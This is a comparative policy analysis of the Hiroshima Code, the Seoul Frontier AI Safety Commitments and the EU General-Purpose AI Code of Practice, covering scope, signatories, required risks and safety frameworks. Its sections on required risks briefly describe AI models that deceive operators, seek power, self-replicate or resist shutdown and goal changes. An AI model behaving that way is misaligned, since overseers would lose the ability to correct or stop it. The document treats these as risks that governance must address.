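# The Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice compared

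## What are the three documents, and whom do they address?

The Hiroshima Code of Conduct, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice are voluntary statements of what developers of the most capable AI models should do about safety. The governments of the Group of Seven (G7), a forum of large industrial democracies, issued the Hiroshima Code in October 2023. Sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul Commitments) at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Independent experts wrote the EU Code, which dates from July 2025. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence.

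Under all three documents, developers are to test their models for dangerous capabilities, report the results and guard the models against theft. But even where the wording is similar, the Hiroshima Code is a request from governments, the Seoul Commitments are promises by companies, and the EU Code is an optional way for companies to comply with the law.

### Authors, form and legal status

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (the Hiroshima Code) is eight pages long. It has a preamble and eleven numbered actions, each with a headline in the imperative and a few paragraphs of detail. The G7 governments call it "voluntary guidance" and make their requests with the words "we call on organizations". Organisations "may endorse" the Code, but it has no signature page. The governments meant it for universities, civil society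 groups and public bodies as well as companies. They also intended it partly as a stopgap while governments work out more lasting and detailed rules, and they left each jurisdiction free to carry out the actions in its own way.

The closest a company can come to signing the Hiroshima Code is to publish a report on its practices. Since 2025 companies have been able to do this on a platform supported by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation. Yasushi Masaki, the OECD's deputy secretary-general, said 25 companies did so in the first year, according to Alliancy's *Hiroshima AI cherche encore ses locuteurs pour devenir un standard mondial*.

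The Seoul Commitments are far shorter, at about 900 words in AGORA's archive copy, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The British and South Korean governments announced them, but the companies make the promises. They "undertake" to develop and deploy their models responsibly and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France. A safety framework is a written policy on how a developer assesses severe risks, limits them and decides whether to proceed. The companies also affirm eight existing best practices, but most of the substance is in the eight numbered paragraphs that follow, I to VIII. No statute backs the commitments, and the companies reserve the right to let their approaches "evolve" if they explain the changes publicly.

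The EU Code is the longest of the three documents. It has three separately authored chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose AI models, ran the drafting. Soder and Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, describe an eleven-month process in which 13 lead scientists wrote the drafts and more than 1,000 participants from industry, academia, civil society and governments commented on them. Three working-group chairs and six vice-chairs wrote the safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*). Its first twelve pages are several times the length of the entire Seoul text and reach only Measure 3.1. Only the English version is official (Future of Life Institute, *Safety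 & Security Chapter*), so its verbs can be compared with those of the other two texts without allowing for translation.

The legal duties are in the AI Act. Article 53 sets documentation and copyright duties for providers of general-purpose AI models (roughly, the companies that put the models on the market). Article 55 adds safety and security duties for the few providers with the most advanced models. Signing the Code is one way to show compliance with both articles, and the Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose.

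The European Commission says that its enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they adhere to the Code. A provider that doesn't sign must show compliance by other means, such as a gap analysis comparing its measures with the Code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to its models. The Code therefore has some influence even on companies that refuse to sign it. A signatory can opt out of a chapter, but it then loses the benefit of signing for that part of the law. It can also withdraw from the Code at any time.

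The EU Code is less binding than common descriptions suggest. Samwald and colleagues write in their statement of objectives that adherence is not "conclusive evidence of compliance", so the AI Office could in principle find that a company had breached the Act even if it had followed every measure. Soder and Prović speak of "enforceable measures", but strictly only the Act is enforceable. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* records that the Act's supervisory powers over providers of general-purpose AI took effect on 2 August 2026. The OECD calls the Code a "co-regulatory instrument", which seems about right, since it is a voluntary tool to help companies comply with a mandatory law.

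### Which models count

Each text has its own term for the technology it covers, and the terms do not pick out the same models.

The Hiroshima Code covers "advanced AI systems", which the G7 describe as the most advanced AI systems, including the most advanced foundation models (large models that can serve many purposes) and generative AI systems. The G7 set no threshold for "most advanced", such as a test score or an amount of computing power. Because the description says "including", it can also cover systems that are neither foundation models nor generative.

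The Seoul Commitments use the term "frontier AI" for general-purpose AI models or systems that can handle many kinds of task and are at least as capable as "the most advanced models". Read literally, this covers only AI that is level with the best at a given moment, so a model no longer qualifies once competitors have clearly overtaken it. Only the company decides whether its model qualifies.

The safety chapter of the EU Code applies to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Systemic risk is the AI Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the Act, a model is presumed to belong in this class if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP (floating-point operations, the elementary calculations that make up training). A provider can argue that its model does not belong there, and the Commission can also designate a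 model that falls below the threshold.

Soder and Prović counted about 33 models above the threshold in July 2025, while the drafters expected the chapter to cover 5 to 15 providers at any one time. Soder and Prović call this a notable discrepancy, though part of it arises because one provider can have several models. The Commission can change the threshold without new legislation.

Some cases show where the definitions part:

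- A highly capable system for a single scientific task, say predicting the structure of proteins, could be an "advanced AI system" under the Hiroshima Code. It is not general-purpose, so it is neither frontier AI nor a model for the EU safety chapter.
- A general-purpose model that used more than 10^25 FLOP in training but has since fallen well behind the leaders is still within the EU presumption. On a literal reading it is no longer frontier AI.
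- An unusually efficient model that matches the leaders on less computing is frontier AI from the day it does so. For the EU safety chapter to apply, the Commission would have to designate it.
- A general-purpose model of middling ability brings its provider under the transparency and copyright chapters of the EU Code, and under nothing in the Seoul Commitments.
- A leading model that its developer never offers in the EU remains frontier AI, because the Seoul Commitments have no territorial limit. The AI Act's duties attach to the European market.

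The documents also differ in whether they cover models or systems. A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it, including the interface, tools and other software. The Hiroshima and Seoul texts cover both. The EU Code's safety chapter (Samwald and colleagues) is limited to models by recital (b), which partly loosens that limit by adding that an assessment should consider the software into which the model may reasonably be expected to be integrated. A company that builds a powerful agent on another company's model could therefore fall within the Hiroshima Code, while the EU chapter would apply to the model's supplier.

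### How firm is a sentence?

The difference in force comes mostly from the verbs. "Will", "undertake" and "commit to" express a promise, provided somebody has agreed to it, while "should" expresses an expectation. "Are encouraged to" expresses an invitation, which a developer can decline without departing from the text. "May" and "could" introduce options or examples.

The EU safety chapter uses verbs fairly consistently to distinguish aims from specific tasks. Signatories "commit to" a general aim at the start of each commitment and "will" do particular things in the numbered measures beneath it. In the recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at the front, they only "recognise" that certain things "should" happen. The recitals guide how the measures are read and generally don't add separate tasks.

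The Seoul Commitments use a single "will" for each group of paragraphs and "should" for much of the detail. Under paragraph II, for example, companies "will" set thresholds and "should" include an explanation of how they chose them.

The Hiroshima Code normally uses "should", with "are encouraged to" as a weaker form, but it also uses "commit". In Action 1 the G7 write that organisations "commit to devote attention to the following risks as appropriate", and Action 8 has similar language. This is odd, because the governments were in effect drafting promises for organisations that had not signed anything. For a developer that has not endorsed the Code, "commit" can be no more binding than "should".

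Qualifiers can undo a strong verb. "As appropriate" leaves it to someone's judgement whether, or how far, to act. "Where feasible" is narrower on its face, because it excuses only what cannot be done, though in a voluntary text the developer usually judges that too. A "will" with "as appropriate" attached may demand less than a bare "should". One example from each text:

- Hiroshima Code, Action 2: organisations "are encouraged to consider, for example, facilitating" the discovery of flaws by users and third parties. The verb is an invitation, and it invites them only to consider something, which is itself only an example. A developer could do nothing at all here and remain within the wording.
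- Seoul Commitments, paragraph I: companies will assess risks before they deploy a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The promise is firm for deployment and discretionary for training, within one sentence.
- EU Code, Measure 1.4: signatories "will provide the AI Office with (unredacted) access to their Framework" within five business days of confirming it. There is a recipient and a deadline, and an outsider can check whether the company met it.

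Parts of the EU Code also leave room for judgment. Under Measure 2.2, signatories commit to developing "appropriate" risk scenarios, and "appropriate" covers both the number of scenarios and their level of detail. Unlike with the other two documents, however, a supervisor can tell a signatory that its idea of "appropriate" was wrong. Under recital (i), signatories accept that every measure must be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and together with AI Office guidance. Recital (a) adds that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art.

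The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) is a report on how to interpret Commitment 8 alone, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It applies the standard methods of legal interpretation, which consider the ordinary meaning of the words, their context and their purpose. It also draws on general principles of EU law such as proportionality. The Hiroshima Code is unlikely to receive a similar analysis, since no authority would act on the result.

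### Who signed what

The table below has no column for the Hiroshima Code because the Code has no signatories. The table takes the home countries of the original Seoul companies from TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* and the entries for the EU Code from the European Commission's list as it stood in September 2026.

| Seoul Commitments | EU Code, September 2026 | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Whole Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI (US); Cohere (Canada); Mistral AI (France) |
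| May 2024 | Safety and security chapter only | xAI (US) |
| May 2024 | Not on the list | Inflection AI, Meta (US); G42, Technology Innovation Institute (UAE); Naver, Samsung Electronics (South Korea); Zhipu.ai (China) |
| February 2025 | Not on the list | Magic, Nvidia (US); 01.AI, MiniMax (China) |
| Not signed | On the list | AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow, WRITER |

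Of the sixteen original Seoul companies, eight signed the whole EU Code, seven did not sign, and one, xAI, signed a single chapter. xAI has to show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements on transparency and copyright. The seven that did not sign include every Seoul company from Asia or the Gulf, as well as Meta, which had announced its decision before the first list of signatories appeared (Euronews, *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*, 2025). Additions in February 2025 brought the Seoul list to twenty companies (MLex, 2025).

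The thirteen companies in the last row are on the Commission's list, but that does not by itself show that each has taken on the safety measures. A provider with no systemic-risk model and no plan to build one may treat the safety chapter as optional.

The EU list has also become shorter. Euronews counted about 26 early signatories in August 2025, but in September 2026 there were 21, plus xAI. Accexible, for example, was on the European Commission's list in April 2026 but was gone by September. The Commission gives no reason on its page. A separate EU code, on marking AI-generated content, has many more signatories (266, by the Commission's count).

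### Are these still the current texts?

Nobody appears to have amended or replaced any of the three by December 2026. The G7 promised in 2023 to review and update the Hiroshima Code "as necessary", but the Hiroshima AI Process' official collection, *Documents of Achievement*, still had the same Code in February 2026. The reporting questionnaire has changed, and the G7 digital ministers commended a revised version in May 2026 without announcing any change to the Code. In October they agreed to consider common methods for assessing AI risks, according to Jiji Press' *G7 Ministers Vow Closer Cooperation on AI Safety*.

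The official page for the Seoul text, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), shows one update since publication on 21 May 2024, which only added companies. The AI Office has said it will review the EU Code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Existing signatures would not automatically carry over to a new version, which the Commission would invite signatories to sign.

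The Paris Call, a possible successor to the voluntary texts, appeared on 9 November 2026 and is reproduced in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Six governments, ten companies and several research and civil society groups signed it. The signatories credit the Hiroshima process and the Seoul Commitments with laying groundwork, and commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of frontier models, "building on existing frameworks". The older texts therefore stay in place for now. Five of the twenty Seoul companies signed: Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Google, Meta, the United States and China did not, according to Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026).

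## Which risks must a developer look for?

The G7's Hiroshima Code lists seven risks. Companies that signed the Seoul Commitments promise to deal with "severe risks" but name none, so each company decides which risks count as severe. Signatories of the EU Code must always examine four specified risks and follow a set procedure to find out whether their model poses any others.

### The seven Hiroshima risks

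The G7 list is in Action 1, where the governments describe what developers should have in mind when they design tests. It covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, such as a system that makes it easier for people to develop, acquire or use weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities, such as finding and exploiting flaws in software;
- risks to health and safety, including from systems that control physical equipment or interfere with critical infrastructure;
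- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- societal risks and risks to individuals and communities, such as harmful bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy law;
- threats to democratic values and human rights, including disinformation and harm to privacy;
- a single event that sets off a chain reaction, with serious effects on as much as a whole city, field of activity or community.

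The list is loosely organized. Privacy appears twice, and the last item is a way for harm to spread rather than a separate harm. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid would fit under cyber capabilities, critical infrastructure and chain reactions. This overlap matters little in a voluntary text, because the developer's choice of heading has no consequences.

The G7 do not rank the seven risks, and they ask developers to attend to them only "as appropriate". They add that cyber capabilities can also help defenders, so it may be right to leave them in a system. Just after the list, the G7 single out "systemic risks" for mitigation but never define the term, so it lacks the technical meaning it has in the AI Act.

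### "Severe risks" in the Seoul Commitments

In the Seoul text that AGORA archived, the companies define "frontier AI" and "home governments" but not "severe risks". They promise a safety framework "focused on severe risks", and they promise thresholds (the levels at which a risk becomes intolerable) only for those risks. In paragraph I, however, they promise to assess "the risks" of their models, without limiting these to severe ones, and say that assessments should consider foreseeable use as well as misuse. A company could therefore assess its model for bias under paragraph I, decide that bias is not severe, and have nothing more to do about it under paragraphs II to IV.

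Paragraph II limits this freedom a little. Companies should set thresholds with input from trusted actors, including their home governments "as appropriate", and the thresholds should align with international agreements those governments have joined. A company based in a country that has joined the Biological Weapons Convention would find it awkward to leave such weapons out of its thresholds. Companies should also give specific examples of intolerable situations, which would help outsiders work out which risks a company has left out.

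An open term lets a company add new risks without renegotiating the text, which is useful because no list written in May 2024 could have included every danger of later models. But it also lets two companies keep the same promise while looking for different risks, and a critic can't point to a line of the text that either company has failed to meet.

### The EU procedure, step by step

The safety chapter of the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires a signatory to carry out an open-ended search for risks and to include four specified risks whatever the search finds (Measures 2.1 and 2.2 and Appendix 1).

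Under the EU Code, a signatory first lists the risks that could stem from its model and might be systemic. It works from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code gives examples that signatories "will draw upon" at this stage, including major accidents, discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. The signatory must also take into account what it knows about this model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must consult more general evidence, such as research literature and incident databases, and any relevant information from the AI Office or the AI Act's scientific panel.

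Next it analyses the nature of each risk on the list. Appendix 1.2 has three "essential characteristics", which come from the AI Act's definition of systemic risk:

1. The risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
2. It has a significant impact on the EU market.
3. The impact can spread at scale along the value chain, from the model's provider to the businesses that build on the model and the people who use their products.

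Six further characteristics count towards classifying a risk as systemic. The risk may grow with a model's capabilities, grow with the model's reach, develop quickly, trigger other risks, be hard to reverse, or involve a few people causing disproportionate harm.

The signatory also analyses where each risk comes from. Appendix 1.3 gives a non-exhaustive list of 37 possible sources: 14 capabilities (such as long-horizon planning), 10 propensities, or behavioural tendencies (such as colluding with other AI systems), and 13 other factors (such as the number of users and how easily someone could remove the safeguards).

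The signatory uses this analysis to decide which risks are systemic, the step where it has the most discretion. The word "essential" implies that a risk must have all three essential characteristics, but the drafters write only that the characteristics "inform" identification. The definition's language is also unclear and partly redundant, with "high-impact" in one place and "significant impact" in another. Karathanasis examines this language in *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP* and asks whether providers will exploit the ambiguity.

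To the risks it has selected, the signatory adds the four specified systemic risks in Appendix 1.4. It has no discretion to leave any of them out:

- CBRN risk includes accidents as well as attacks.
- Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyber offence concerns large-scale, sophisticated attacks.
- Harmful manipulation is the strategic distortion of what people believe or do, through the targeting of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

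Finally, under Measure 2.2, the signatory writes scenarios describing how each risk it has identified, compulsory or selected, might materialise. A CBRN scenario might describe a small group with some laboratory training that uses the model to get past the step in making a pathogen where it would otherwise have failed. The scenarios affect later work such as testing, where testers must be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who misuse it in the scenario.

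### The lists side by side

In the table, "compulsory" means a developer must assess the risk for every model the text covers. "To be considered" means the text names the risk but leaves the developer some choice about what to do with it. "Absent" means the text does not name it as a risk to assess, though a developer may add it.

| Risk | Hiroshima Code, Action 1 | Seoul Commitments | EU Code, Appendix 1 |
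|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | To be considered | Absent | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | To be considered | Absent | Compulsory |
| Self-replication | To be considered | Absent | Compulsory, as a source of loss of control |
| Other loss of control | Absent, apart from models that train other models | Absent | Compulsory |
| Harmful manipulation | To be considered, as disinformation | Absent | Compulsory |
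| Bias and discrimination | To be considered | Absent | To be considered |
| Privacy | To be considered | Absent | To be considered |
| Threats to democracy | To be considered | Absent | To be considered; compulsory if they arise from manipulation |
| Harm to critical infrastructure | To be considered | Absent | To be considered; compulsory if it arises from cyber-attack |
| Chain reactions | To be considered | Absent | To be considered, as a characteristic of other risks |
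| Environmental harm | Absent (but in Action 8) | Absent | To be considered |
| Child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images | Absent | Absent | To be considered |
| Concentration of power | Absent | Absent | To be considered |

The Hiroshima and EU lists both include CBRN, cyber offence and self-replication, but describe them differently. The Hiroshima code's example of CBRN risk is a lower barrier to entry for weapons. The EU code also covers models that significantly increase the impact an attacker can achieve. Its wording plainly includes a model that makes an expert's weapon deadlier but is no use to amateurs, which the Hiroshima code's example does not describe. The EU wording on cyber offence is narrower in one respect, because it covers only large-scale, sophisticated attacks.

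The Hiroshima Code lists self-replication as a separate risk, while the EU Code treats it as one of several things that may lead to loss of control, alongside deception, power-seeking and resistance to changes in the model's goals. Loss of control is therefore a much broader risk. It could arise from a model that misleads its operators about what it is doing but never copies itself. Such a model would match nothing in the Hiroshima list except perhaps the general item on safety.

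Bias and privacy have the same label in both columns, but for different reasons. The Hiroshima Code treats them the same way as biological weapons, because the G7 attach "as appropriate" to the whole list of risks. The EU Code gives them as examples that a signatory must draw on when it compiles its first list but may then discard. The EU signatory has a firmer duty to look for these risks, but also explicit grounds for not pursuing them.

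### One model, three findings

Suppose a developer is preparing a leading general-purpose model for release in the EU. Its testers find that the model ranks job applicants unfairly based on their ethnic origin, gives a novice real help in making a biological weapon, and can copy itself to other machines.

The biological finding is the simplest. It matches the first Hiroshima risk, so the developer should evaluate and mitigate it. Under the G7's preamble, organisations should also not deploy systems in ways that facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to security. Under the Seoul Commitments, the developer must assess the risk and, if it has classed biological weapons as a severe risk, as it probably has, compare the finding with its threshold. A signatory of the EU Code had to list CBRN as a risk before testing anything, and must now work the finding into its scenarios, analyse the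 risk and decide whether it is acceptable.

The Hiroshima code lists self-replication by name, so the developer should evaluate and mitigate it. Under the Seoul commitments, more depends on the company, because a developer might not consider copying a serious risk unless the model also evades shutdown. But companies do affirm a commitment to red-teaming (testing a model by trying to make it fail or cause harm) for "severe and novel threats", and copying could reasonably count as a novel one. Under the EU code, the developer must examine loss of control regardless. It might argue that the model copied itself only because a tester told it to, and that people could still shut down every copy. This could lead it to estimate a low risk, but it can't use the argument to avoid examining loss of control.

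The three texts differ most over discrimination against the job applicants. The Hiroshima Code lists discrimination as a risk like the other two, so the developer should address it. Action 3 gives harmful bias as an example of what to discuss in the public report on a new release, and Action 11 encourages work on the quality of training data to reduce bias. Under the Seoul Commitments, the developer assesses the risk but may well do nothing more about it. Unfair ranking harms many people, but a company that reserves "severe" for mass casualties could leave it out of its framework without breaking any promise. The companies affirm research on "societal risks" as a best practice, but this does not oblige a developer to fix a particular model.

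Under the EU Code, the finding must go on the initial list, because non-discrimination is one of the examples and the signatory has direct evidence about its own model. The developer then considers the essential characteristics of a systemic risk. The impact could spread at scale if many recruitment firms build on the model, and could be significant for the EU market if enough of them do. But the risk may not be specific to high-impact capabilities, since much weaker models can also rank applicants unfairly. The developer could conclude on that ground that the risk is not systemic. The safety chapter would then not require it to develop scenarios, analyse the risk further or decide whether the risk is acceptable. The AI Office could disagree, since discriminatory bias is among the listed sources of systemic risk, but it would have to argue the point, which it would not have needed to do under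 an earlier draft of the Code.

### How the EU list changed

The European Commission's first draft of the EU code, from late 2024, required signatories to look for six risks: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Signatories could also identify others, such as major accidents or large-scale surveillance. The drafters asked for advice on where sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images belonged.

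The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital-rights group, thought the discrimination item too narrow because the drafters had limited it to "large-scale" and "illegal" discrimination. CDT objected that "large-scale" could lead developers to neglect small minorities, the people the right against discrimination exists to protect, and that nobody yet knew how discrimination law applied to these models.

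The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) kept both limits and cut the list to five by moving automated AI research under "loss of human oversight". It also clarified what discrimination meant, giving the example of models used in high-stakes automated decisions that affect large numbers of people. The model in the job-applicant example would clearly have fit that description if it were widely used. Privacy and sexual abuse material went on a secondary list of risks that signatories had to consider.

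The second draft also gives the drafters' criteria for choosing risks. They considered whether major international documents recognise the risk, whether a model provider can meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone has shown that such assessment is possible. The first international document they named was the Hiroshima Code. Discrimination fits the first criterion well because the G7 list it by name in that code.

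The third draft of the EU Code, from March 2025, moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to an optional one. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* records this change and the four risks that remained compulsory (CBRN, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation). Signatories would consider an optional risk if it was reasonably foreseeable, and select it only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

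The same four risks are compulsory in the final text. For other risks, the drafters replaced the optional list with the five types of risk and the examples that signatories "will draw upon". Signatories must now search for these other risks, but they can still decide afterwards that none of the fundamental-rights risks qualifies.

### The dispute over fundamental rights

Civil society groups objected to the third draft within days. CAIDP, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, called the treatment of fundamental rights "unacceptable" and contrary to the Act. WITNESS also warned in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the changes undermined those rights. In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society organisations objected that external assessors would look only at the risks the provider had identified, and that a provider could withhold information from European companies building on its model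 if the information concerned a risk it had not selected. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, also objected in its *EU AI Act*, having already complained about the list of risks in the first draft.

The drafters had already explained in the third draft that they considered these risks serious but "better addressed" elsewhere. They pointed to the AI Act's rules for AI systems and to three other EU laws: the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act.

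CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) goes through these laws one by one and finds gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for systems apply only if the product built on a model falls into a regulated category. Even for high-risk systems, the duty to manage risks covers only those that the system's developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. If the bias comes from the underlying model, redesigning the product may not remove it.
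- The GDPR protects personal data, but how it applies to AI models is still partly unsettled and depends on the case.
- The Digital Services Act requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights, but only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- The Digital Markets Act applies to large "gatekeeper" companies and has no duties specific to fundamental rights.

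The first of these gaps matters most for the job applicants. If the recruitment product counts as high-risk, its maker has duties but may be unable to correct the model. The model's provider could correct it but has no duty under the safety chapter if it has ruled the risk out. CDT adds that the third draft did not require providers to tell product makers what they had done to detect bias in the training data. The drafters' reasoning works for harms that arise in the product but is much weaker for harms that come from the model.

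The drafters also had an argument based on the definition of systemic risk. In their statement on the final text (in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*), the chairs and vice-chairs write that the core of this definition is a link to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They mention "challenging legal constraints" on their work but do not discuss discrimination.

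CDT argues that a narrow reading of the Act must be wrong because it excludes the Act's own examples. The definition of systemic risk expressly mentions negative effects on fundamental rights, and recital 110 gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples. The Act also treats systemic risk as growing with a model's reach, not only with its capabilities.

The text gives both sides some support. The definition begins with the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" and mentions fundamental rights afterwards, as one of the ways in which such a risk can have a significant impact. On that reading, harm to fundamental rights is not enough by itself. But the drafters did not apply the test very strictly to manipulation, which people have long practised without advanced AI. They described a version that better models make worse, such as personalised persuasion over many exchanges, and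 they could have tried the same with discrimination.

CDT offers some evidence that this would have been possible. It cites research which found that larger models can be more prejudiced against speakers of African-American English even as they understand the dialect better. If that holds more widely, discrimination can get worse as models improve. Under the final text, however, a risk that increases with capability has only a "contributing" characteristic. A provider could accept the research and still argue that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models, because small models are prejudiced too.

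The chairs and vice-chairs wanted the Commission to adopt the narrow reading. They recommended enforcement priorities stating that the obligations apply "only" to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. If the Commission did so, a provider could exclude most ordinary discrimination from the risks it looks for, with little risk of challenge.

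## What must a written safety framework contain?

Under all three texts, a developer should write down how it will deal with the risks it has decided to look for. The EU Code gives signatories a list of required contents and a timetable. The G7 and the Seoul companies left most of these details unspecified.

In Action 5 of the Hiroshima Code, the G7 ask organisations to "develop, implement and disclose" policies on AI governance and risk management. The policies should include processes for identifying, assessing, preventing and addressing risks, "where feasible" throughout a system's life. They should also cover "the range of risks associated with AI systems", so a policy limited to catastrophic misuse would fall short. The G7 also ask organisations to disclose privacy policies "where appropriate", which neither the Seoul Commitments nor the EU safety chapter asks for. The G7 do not ask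 for a single document, so a company could spread the material over a privacy notice, a page of principles and a risk policy.

The framework that the Seoul companies promised is a single published document. The text in AGORA's archive doesn't list what the framework must contain, but paragraph VIII refers to the framework "as described under I-VI", so those six paragraphs presumably serve as the list. Only three of them use verbs that call for something to be written down. Companies will "set out" thresholds (II), "articulate" how they will identify and implement mitigations (III) and "set out explicit processes" for a model that reaches a threshold (IV).

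Paragraphs V and VI are mostly about conduct, so a company could follow both and write very little about them in its framework. Under V, companies keep investing in their ability to carry out the earlier paragraphs, which should include checking whether their mitigations are still adequate. They also contribute to emerging standards and science and take them into account. Under VI, they adhere to paragraphs I to V and assign people and resources to doing so.

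### The EU list

Under Measure 1.1 of the EU Code, signatories create a "state-of-the-art" framework that takes into account the models they are developing, selling or using. A model that a company keeps for its own use therefore counts too. The framework begins with a high-level description of the company's processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk, both existing and planned. Samwald and colleagues then list what else it must contain:

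- the trigger points at which the company will run extra, lighter evaluations, with reasons for choosing them (a trigger could be a date, an amount of training computation or a widening of user access);
- the criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, including the systemic risk tiers, which are measurable levels of capability;
- a high-level description of the mitigations the company would need at each tier;
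- a forecast of when the company will have a model above the highest tier that any of its models has already reached;
- whether outsiders such as governments influence the decision to proceed with a model and, if so, by what process;
- who is responsible for what;
- how the company will update the framework and decide that a new version is final.

The other two texts contain parts of this list:

| EU framework, Measure 1.1 | Hiroshima Code | Seoul Commitments |
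|---|---|---|
| Trigger points | No, though Action 1 asks for tests at "several checkpoints" | No, though paragraph I names stages for risk assessment |
| Acceptance criteria | No | Yes, as thresholds (II) |
| Mitigations for each tier | In part: mitigation measures, but no tiers (Action 5) | In part: how the company will identify and implement mitigations (III) |
| Forecast of the next tier | No | No, only monitoring of how close a model is to a threshold (II) |
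| Role of outside input | No | Yes, and on more subjects (VIII) |
| Responsibilities | Yes, in general terms (Action 5) | Yes, in general terms (VI) |
| Update process | In part: regular updates (Action 5) | In part: public reasons for changes (opening text) |

Of the items the EU Code requires, the forecast has the least precedent in the older texts. Suppose a company has defined four tiers for cyber offence and its best model has reached the second. Under the Code, it must estimate when it will have a model above the second tier. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it can draw on forecasts made with other providers, but the company must state its assumptions and uncertainties. A company that signed the Seoul Commitments only has to know how far its present model is from the threshold.

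A forecast gives the AI Office some warning and makes it harder for a company to say later that a dangerous capability surprised it. But the Code attaches no penalty to a wrong forecast. Under recital (d), what companies tell the AI Office about future developments is "subject to change".

The EU Code borrows its approach to outside input from the Seoul Commitments. The European Commission's second draft cites paragraph VIII of the Commitments and explains that a company need not involve outsiders in its decisions, only disclose whether it does. The final Code works the same way, so a company can comply by writing that nobody outside has a say. The item in Measure 1.1 of the Code covers only the decision to proceed, whereas the Seoul paragraph has companies explain how outsiders take part, "if at all", in assessing the risks, judging whether the framework is adequate and checking whether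 the company follows it.

Soder and Prović write that the EU framework resembles the policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had but is more specific, giving predefined risk thresholds as their example. Thresholds are a weak example of how it differs from the Seoul text, because paragraph II of that text already included them. The forecasts, trigger points and deadlines are newer.

The law firm Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Its Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* says, by contrast, that the drafters removed detail about frameworks from the final text and relied more on general principles, which left companies without clarity. A comparison with the second draft partly supports this. That draft also required a framework to explain whether and how the company would release a model in stages, and how work could resume after a decision to halt it. The final list includes neither, and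 staged access is now one example of a safety mitigation. The drafters also dropped the numerical performance indicators that had accompanied many of the measures. However, the final text still requires seven specific items rather than a set of general principles.

The larger gap may be in the level of detail required. The framework need only give a "high-level description" of the mitigations for each tier and of the company's processes overall. Measure 1.2 also requires signatories to implement the processes and measures they outline, so the AI Office can hold a company to any demanding test its framework describes. This gives companies an incentive to write less and describe their tests loosely, which leaves them more freedom. The main check on this incentive is the requirement that the framework be state-of-the-art, which lets the AI Office compare one company's document with the best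 of the others.

### Adopting and revising the framework

The deadline for the Seoul companies' frameworks was the French summit in February 2025. The G7 set no deadline for the Hiroshima policies. A signatory to the EU Code must confirm its first framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model in the systemic-risk class, and at least two weeks before it places the model on the market.

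If a company notifies the Commission on 1 March and plans to release the model on 5 April, it must confirm the framework by 22 March, two weeks before release. If the release is planned for September instead, the framework is due by 29 March, four weeks after notification. Article 52 of the AI Act requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the condition for the systemic-risk class, which can happen before training is over. The framework can therefore be due months before anyone outside the company uses the model.

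A framework is defined as "confirmed" once it has received the approvals that the company's own procedures require. The company's internal rules therefore determine when its five business days for giving the AI Office access start. For a first framework, the outer deadlines limit how long a company can put off approval. For later versions the limit is less definite, because the company must update the framework "without undue delay" after an assessment.

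Signatories must assess the framework at least every twelve months after placing the model on the market. They must do so sooner if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the framework, or their adherence to it, has been or will be materially undermined. Such grounds could include a serious incident or a new technique that defeats the company's safeguards.

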